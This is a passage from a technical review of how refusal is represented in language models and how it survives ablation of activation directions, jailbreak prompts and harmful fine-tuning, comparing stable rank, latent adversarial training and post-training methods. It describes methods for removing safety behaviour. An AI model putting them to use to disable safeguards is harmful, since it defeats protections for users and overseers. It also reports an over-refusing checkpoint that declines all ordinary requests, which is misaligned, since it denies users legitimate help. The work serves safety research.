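To test the second half of the hypothesis, the researchers measured what share of the update's length lay in the top directions before and after they fine-tuned the model on maths problems. The share always fell, and it tended to fall further in models that lost more safety. But it would also fall if fine-tuning changed nothing along those directions. Suppose 30% of an update's squared length lies in the top directions, and fine-tuning adds a change of equal size that is perpendicular to the update and entirely outside those directions. Their share of the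 new total would be 15%.

The intervention in *LoX* is stronger evidence. Perin and colleagues strengthened the top six directions by adding 1.25 times their part of the update to the trained model. After further training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, harmful requests succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 52% without the change. After training on maths problems, they succeeded 0% of the time instead of 11%, and maths accuracy was 36.5% instead of 37.1%. The benefit was smaller in a Mistral 7B model trained on the same amount of preference data, where the success rate after training on Alpaca was 66% instead of 69%. That model received a smaller boost because the larger one made its output nonsensical.

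### Whether safety has its own subspace

Even if a few directions strongly affect safety, they may also affect everything else the model does. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They took the top directions of two kinds of update, one from a model's full alignment training and the other from fine-tuning its base version on safe answers only. They then trained the resulting models on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along those directions.

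The top directions contained no more of the new updates than random directions did, whether the new training was useful or harmful. The researchers report that the part of each update in the top directions still had a larger effect on behaviour, improving maths accuracy more after maths training and increasing harmfulness more after harmful training. They conclude that weight changes in these directions are generally powerful, and that the directions are not specific to safety.

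Some differences are small. After harmful training, keeping the top 75% of directions gave Llama 3.2 1B a harmfulness score of 3.66 on a five-point scale, versus 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 1.90, versus 1.92 and 1.83 for the controls. Any two sets that each contain 75% of the directions must overlap heavily, so this comparison could not have produced a large gap.

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly. All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training. If safety had its own subspace, alignment training and harmful training should change the same directions, since they push safety in opposite ways. The maths and harmful updates start from the same model, which may explain part of the result. Altaf found that updates from unrelated data overlapped four to six times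 more than random subspaces when training began from the same weights. But a shared starting point can't explain why, in the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update.

These findings and those of Jain and colleagues could both be true of the same model, although they seem to conflict. Suppose the safety update is $u v_1^\top$ and the maths update is $u v_2^\top$, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ perpendicular. Both updates have output direction $u$, so their output subspaces overlap completely. But an activation along $v_1$ triggers only the safety update, and one along $v_2$ triggers only the maths update. Judging by the formulas in their paper, Ponkshe and colleagues compare output directions, whereas Jain and colleagues found the contrast between safe and unsafe inputs in the input directions. Repeating the overlap test with input directions would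 help show whether the findings conflict.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) later reached the opposite conclusion from Ponkshe and colleagues. In *LSSF*, they describe safety information as low-rank and isolated from a model's general abilities. Their "safety vector" is the reverse of an update from harmful fine-tuning. They keep the part that lies in a subspace computed from layer outputs on 128 harmful prompts, and add it to models that have lost their refusals during other training.

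In Llama 3.1 8B, trained to classify news articles, this raised refusals on AdvBench from 4% to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. An earlier method that adds a whole safety vector reached 51% refusals and 69% accuracy. The projection clearly helps, but these results don't show that the subspace is specific to safety. Layer outputs on harmful prompts also vary with topic and grammar, and a subspace computed from harmless prompts might work as well.

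The size of the added vector may matter as much as its direction. When Altaf edited the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B, shrinking the whole update by about a quarter raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62.3% to 65.8%. Shrinking only its weaker directions, to reach the same overall size, gave 62.9%. On a second benchmark, both edits appeared to lower accuracy. A test of a safety subspace should therefore include a random subspace and a version that rescales the whole vector.

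### Checks on released checkpoints

Anyone can compute an update by subtracting one published set of weights from another, but rounding can distort the result. Developers usually release models in bf16, which keeps 8 significant bits per number. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding often erases a smaller change. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored weights this way, between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed.

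Rounding also adds many tiny singular values, which inflate measures that count weak directions. Counting the entries that are exactly zero is a quick way to spot the problem. In OLMo 2 1B, these made up 39% of the update from preference training and 52% of the update from reinforcement learning. According to Altaf's simulation, only 13% and 3% of the directions in these updates were stronger than any that rounding alone could produce. The updates had very low stable ranks, 0.012 and 0.013, but he draws no conclusions about preference training from them.

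The two checkpoints may also be unrelated. The weights of the supervised version of OLMo 2 1B have a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of the base model, which is the obvious choice of base. The closest match, at 0.995, is an intermediate checkpoint that the developers published separately. Stable rank would not have revealed the mistake, because it was 0.077 for the unrelated pair and 0.080 for the correct one, both far below the noise value of 0.336. A cosine near 1 is good evidence of shared ancestry, but heavy further training can lower it. It was between 0.20 and 0.60 for models specialised in maths or code.

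Even a correct, accurately stored update needs to be compared with one from training unrelated to safety. The amount of training has to match, but it can be measured in more than one way. Python files are long, so Altaf's code run took only 680 optimiser steps, compared with 1,840 for instructions. Training on code for about as many steps as on instructions raised the code run's stable rank from 0.094 to 0.114, a larger change than the differences in stable rank between the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs in the same model.

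Liu and colleagues found much less varied wording in a safety dataset than in general training data, so a concentrated update from refusal training could come from learning a stock reply rather than learning to recognise harm. A good control would train the same starting model, with the same number of examples and steps, to give an equally repetitive reply to a harmless category of request, such as questions about cooking.

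## What dimension says about robustness

According to one argument, refusal that depends on a few directions is fragile because someone who can edit a model's activations has only those directions to remove. Spreading refusal over many directions should therefore make the model safer. Nakamura's version of the argument starts from a measured rank. Suppose $k$ principal components hold 95% of the shift that alignment training produced in a model's activations on harmful prompts. Replacing the activations along those $k$ directions with the base model's would then undo 95% of the shift.

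This requires access to the model's internals, and Nakamura's version also requires the base model. Anyone who downloads an open model can read and change its activations, and so could an insider or a thief with the weights of a closed model. A person using a chat service can only send prompts. Nakamura therefore limits the claim to edits of the residual stream and excludes jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning. A model can resist one of these threats and fail against another, so calling it robust means little without specifying the threat.

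Even for internal edits, removing 95% of the variance does not necessarily remove 95% of the refusals. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rank of the three chat models that Nakamura tested, but stopping its refusals required ablating the most components. If rank measured fragility, this model should have been the easiest to disable.

### Refusal that needs every direction, or any one

Suppose five coordinates encode refusal. Each is 0 for a harmless prompt. For a harmful prompt, each is 2 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the others. Among harmful prompts, each coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio is 5.

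Two models could have exactly these activations but different rules for refusing. The first refuses only if all five coordinates are above 1, and the second refuses if any coordinate is above 1. Both refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one. Ablating a single coordinate, which sets it to 0, stops all refusals in the first model, but the second keeps refusing until all five are ablated. Any measure of the activations, whether it uses the spectrum or the distances between neighbours, gives the same value for both models, because they differ only in how later layers use the activations.

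Ablating the refusal direction, which points equally along all five coordinates, also affects the two models differently. It subtracts the average of the five values from each. The resulting values add up to zero, so they can't all be above 1, and the model that needs all five above 1 never refuses. The model that needs only one above 1 still refuses when exactly one or two of the original values were 4, which is true of 15 of the 32 possible combinations, or 47% of harmful prompts.

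A model can also have a backup refusal coordinate when its participation ratio is low. If one refusal coordinate has variance 100 and an independent second one has variance 1, the ratio is 1.02, but if the model refuses on either coordinate, both must be removed to disable refusal. Conversely, a concept cone with more dimensions may mean more ways to disable refusal rather than more backups, because ablating any one of its directions stops refusals.

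### Equal rank in a small network

Nakamura tested whether raising the rank makes a safety rule harder to remove, using a small network with 20 inputs and 128 units in each hidden layer. The network's ordinary task was to output 1 if $X_4X_5 - X_6X_7$ was positive and 0 otherwise. The safety rule required it to output 0 whenever the first three inputs were all above 1.

Nakamura trained the network to follow this rule by ordinary fine-tuning and by fine-tuning with an extra loss term that rewarded a more spread-out change in activations. Nakamura then ablated the 40 or 80 directions in which the activations had changed most and measured how often the network still followed the rule. The rank in the table is the share of the 128 available components needed to hold 95% of the change.

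| Training | Rank | Before ablation | 40 directions ablated | 80 directions ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Spreading term, strength 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spreading term, strength 5 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spreading term, strength 15 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Spreading term, strength 50 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

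The networks trained at strengths 5 and 50 have the same measured rank, about 51 components. After the same number of ablations, one follows the rule every time and the other follows it 10% of the time. Nakamura concludes that rank can help diagnose the structure of a change but makes a poor training target, since pushing it up too hard improved neither robustness nor compliance. Even before any ablation, networks trained with a stronger spreading term followed the rule less reliably.

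Networks of equal rank behaved differently after ablation, but the gap between 1.00 and 0.10 may exaggerate the difference in how well the rule survived. The ordinary task's answer is 0 half the time, so a network that lost the rule but kept the task would still comply in about 50% of cases. A score of 0.10 is well below that, which suggests that ablation pushed the network towards answering 1 whatever the input. The perfect scores could also come from a damaged network that always answers 0. Accuracy on the ordinary task after ablation would show whether the robust networks had kept the rule or were answering 0 to everything.

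### Varied refusal openings

Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets proposes that this repetition is one reason refusal becomes concentrated, and that more varied openings could make refusal harder to remove. The experiments use OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a small open model.

The proposal starts from the loss on the first token of a refusal. For training example $i$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the final-layer activation is

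$$g_i = -w_{r_i} + W p_i.$$

Here $w_{r_i}$ is the output vector for the token that opens the refusal, and $Wp_i$ is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probability for each token. Training moves activations against the gradient, and so towards $w_{r_i}$. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes activations towards the same vector.

A short lemma makes the effect of repetition exact. Write the first tokens as a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column for its opening token and zeros elsewhere. No row has a 1 in two columns, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are simply the number of times each token occurs. With $N$ examples, these counts add up to $N$. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest count and $f_{\max}$ the corresponding share, then

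$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{N}{c_{\max}} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}}.$$

The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening token. If 60 of 80 refusals (75%) begin with "I", the stable rank is $1/0.75$, or 1.33, whether the other 20 all begin with "Sorry" or have 20 different openings. If eight openings are equally common, it is 8. To raise the stable rank, developers have to make the most common opening less common, and adding a few rare alternatives barely does that.

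The lemma describes the training targets, and a model's activations may not follow them. Two openings count as different tokens even if their output vectors are nearly the same, and the term $Wp_i$ can add a shared direction. The gradient must also propagate back to the middle layers, where ablation works best. If backpropagating through one layer multiplied every example's gradient by the same invertible matrix, the stable rank could change by at most a factor of $\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of that matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. Even with $\kappa = 2$ at each layer, eight layers would allow a factor of $4^8$, or 65,536, which is too loose to be useful. The bound also assumes the same matrix for every example, but in a real transformer the matrix differs from prompt to prompt.

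Labunets therefore measured the change directly. He kept the model and 80 harmful prompts fixed and varied the number of different openings in the paired refusals from 1 to 16. The stable rank of the gradients generally rose with the number of openings and was always 1.9 to 2.5 times as high at layer 7 as at layer 15, the last layer. The results fit the lemma less closely, since the gradients' stable rank at layer 7 ranged from about half to nearly twice that of the targets.

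One experiment connected gradients to refusal by taking one small training step on each example and recording how the activations moved. It compared these movements with the activations for harmful prompts minus the average harmless activation, a matrix whose average row is the refusal direction. Both matrices had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 with 60 prompts. Training on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while training on harmful answers or random English words moved them the other way. The match was only partial, since the strongest direction of movement at layer 7 had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The overlap between the remaining directions depended more on the set of prompts than on whether the target was a refusal.

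### Testing varied openings against ablation

The best evidence that varied openings help comes from a fine-tuning experiment by Labunets. He trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the refusals, which used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 openings in nearly equal numbers. By the lemma, the targets had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The last two fall short of 12 and 16 because 40 doesn't divide evenly by either number. He stopped each run when the model first refused at least 60% of the questions, then ablated the difference-of-means direction. With more openings, the activations had a higher stable rank and ablation removed fewer refusals.

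A second experiment left the model unchanged and selected harmful prompts by how their refusals in the dataset began. Prompt sets with more distinct refusal openings again had a higher stable rank, and ablation had a somewhat smaller effect. This is weaker evidence, because changing the openings also meant changing the prompts. The model's own refusals varied far less in their openings than the dataset's refusals did, so the more varied sets may have just covered a wider range of requests.

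This stable rank can rise even if refusal doesn't use more directions. Suppose the refusal direction has length 10 and the harmful prompts scatter around it with a total variance of 50, spread thinly over many other directions. The stable rank is about $150/100$, or 1.5. If the refusal direction shrinks to length 5 and the scatter stays the same, the stable rank rises to $75/25$, or 3. Ablation would then remove less from each activation because the refusal direction is shorter. Reporting its length for each number of openings would help distinguish this shrinkage from a real spread of refusal over more directions.

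Labunets's comparison of released checkpoints also counts against a simple link between rank and fragility. The version of OLMo 2 1B with only supervised fine-tuning lost fewer refusals to ablation than the versions that went on to preference training and reinforcement learning, yet the stable ranks and the lengths of the refusal directions were largely the same across versions.

The study used one small model family, English prompts and a training loss on only the first token. It estimated each direction and tested ablation on the same prompts, which favours the attacker. The fine-tuning runs also took different numbers of steps to reach 60%. The largest gap is that the study tested only one direction at a time. If 16 openings spread refusal over four directions, ablating those four might work as well as ablating one did before. Labunets leaves this open and doesn't expect varied openings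 to be a complete defence.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well under disturbances chosen to make it fail. Latent adversarial training applies these disturbances to the model's internal activations instead of its input. One might expect a model trained this way to spread refusal across more dimensions, since it has to keep refusing while its activations are disturbed.

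The opposite happened in Llama 2 7B. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of the model: the standard chat model, one trained with disturbances to the input token embeddings, and one trained with disturbances to the residual stream at the fourth layer. They subtracted the activations on 100 harmless prompts from those on 100 harmful ones and examined the singular values of the differences. Then they ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused.

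| Version | First component | Second component | Stable rank | Still refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat model | 49% | 5% | 2.0 | 20.4% |
| Disturbed input vectors | 44% | 5% | 2.3 | 38.1% |
| Disturbed activations (latent) | 54% | 20% | 1.9 | 16.9% |

The order of the models fits the fragility argument, because the model with the lowest stable rank kept the fewest refusals and the one with the highest kept the most. The sizes of the changes fit it badly. Latent training greatly changed the spectrum, quadrupling the second component's share, but lowered the refusal rate by only 3.5 points, and the 95% confidence intervals for the latent and standard models overlap. Training with disturbed input vectors hardly changed the spectrum but nearly doubled the refusal rate.

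Abbas and colleagues also tested each model with directions taken from the others. The direction from the latent-trained model suppressed the most refusals in all three. The 38.1% therefore depends partly on the direction used in the test. A model can look robust because the researcher estimated its refusal direction poorly, even if a better estimate would suppress its refusals. Latent training may also have made refusal easier to locate more than it made refusal easier to break, and the latent-trained model did hold up better than the standard one against directions from other models.

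### Robustness to prompts

Ablation removes a direction from the model's activations, while a jailbreak prompt can only change the text from which the model computes them. A refusal mechanism could therefore be easy to ablate and still hard to bypass with a prompt.

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the spectrum and jailbreak success during training. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on harmful requests containing adversarial strings, which they kept updating as the model changed. At several points they tested the model on a fixed set of such attacks and on harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous.

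| Training step | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 22.8% |

Meanwhile, the spectrum barely changed. The entropy effective rank, computed from eigenvalue shares, stayed between 1.23 and 1.27, the participation ratio changed little, and one component always held more than 95% of the total. The same was true of a comparison model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which 50% to 59% of attacks succeeded over the same steps. By this measure, the adversarially trained model's greater resistance to jailbreaks did not come from a larger number of directions.

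The measure is unusual, though, because each row of the matrix is a difference of means at one layer and token position. The spectrum therefore describes how similar these differences are across the model, not how refusals vary between prompts. The rows also keep their original lengths, and activations tend to grow with depth, so a few late layers may dominate the matrix and hide changes elsewhere.

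The most robust checkpoints were also not useful models. At step 50 the model resisted every attack because it refused everything, and it gave no helpful answer to any of 60 ordinary requests. By step 500 it answered most of them at least partly. When the researchers generated new attacks for that checkpoint, 61.3% succeeded, compared with 25.0% of the attacks in the fixed set.

Ablation also increased refusals at one checkpoint, which the fragility argument would not lead us to expect. At step 500, Lan and colleagues removed the top three directions from the layer where their selection method had located refusal. Successful attacks fell from 25.0% to zero, and the model refused 96.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts. At step 50, the same kind of ablation left only empty or nonsensical replies. Removing directions associated with refusal can evidently strengthen refusal, weaken it or leave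 the model unable to reply coherently, depending on the checkpoint.

### Post-training methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of three training methods is another test of whether spread-out refusal resists jailbreaks. The methods use plain supervised examples, examples with written reasoning, and the preference method ORPO. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused.

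| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 / 6.0 | 59.1 / 0.4 | 51.2 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 47.8 / 59.6 | 44.2 / 36.0 | 35.3 / 62.4 |
| With written reasoning | 45.3 / 42.8 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 36.6 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 31.6 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

All three models resisted jailbreaks best when trained with ORPO. Part of this could come from the data, since ORPO used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000 mostly harmless prompts.

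The researchers measured how concentrated refusal is across parts of the network rather than across directions. They copied the outputs of individual attention heads and MLP layers between runs on harmful and harmless prompts, and recorded how much each one changed the model's tendency to refuse. Many parts can all write along the same direction, so these results don't directly measure participation ratio. They are still relevant to the general claim that spreading refusal out makes it robust.

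Llama's results support the claim. After plain supervised training, one attention head had the dominant effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread across the MLP layers, and the model resisted jailbreaks much better. Gemma's results don't fit the claim, because its refusal was spread almost evenly over the components after both kinds of training, yet jailbreaks succeeded 44.2% of the time after supervised training and 3.4% after ORPO. Training Gemma with written reasoning produced a more uneven pattern than plain supervised training did, but slightly fewer jailbreaks succeeded, and the model refused hardly any harmless prompts.

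Spreading refusal out may also make it harder for developers to correct. Nguyen and colleagues tried to strengthen refusal in the supervised version of Gemma by steering a single attention head, but this had little effect. They suggest that the other components, which all had similar influence, compensated. This kind of redundancy would also hinder an attacker trying to weaken refusal.

Adding the refusal direction to whole layers was more effective in some models, but it could also reduce general ability, an effect that can't be seen in spectra of refusal. In Llama, strong steering towards refusal cut accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 35.5% to zero after supervised training, and from 28.5% to zero after ORPO. In Gemma, accuracy stayed within a few points of its original level. None of the three methods produced refusal that was at once spread out, separate from general ability and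 easy to correct with small edits.

### Robustness to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusal behaviour without anyone first finding the refusal directions. A more concentrated safety update can even be more robust to fine-tuning. When Perin and colleagues strengthened the top six directions of a safety update, the update became more concentrated and refusals survived later training better. If those directions initially accounted for 30% of the update's squared length, adding a further 1.25 times their component would raise their share to about 68%.

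Measurements of activations can also look normal in a model that no longer refuses. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, studied six open models that had lost nearly all their refusals after further training on 100 harmful examples. A linear classifier built on each original model's activations could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones in the altered model, scoring between 0.75 and 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training had mainly shifted the scores, so the classifier's old cut-off often no longer worked. Base models that had never learned to refuse separated the two groups almost as well. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore keep a pooled participation ratio low even in a model that refuses nothing.

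The researchers also tested whether knowing where refusal is located helps protect it. They found the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusals back, then repeated the harmful training with every layer up to that depth frozen. In some models, freezing these layers preserved refusal when the training data contained only a few harmful examples, which makes it useful against accidental contamination. With 100 harmful examples, all six models stopped refusing because the unfrozen layers changed.

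A later repair to the weights restored refusal after concentrated harmful updates but failed on an update that was more spread out. Longer training also made the repair less effective, even without any attempt to defeat it.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether an update's participation ratio could predict that a repair would fail. They measured the ratio on 75 harmless fine-tuning runs of Llama 3.1 8B and set a threshold that would falsely flag 5% of them. This threshold flagged 3 of the 14 failed repairs. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning, whose updates were no more spread out than those from harmless training.
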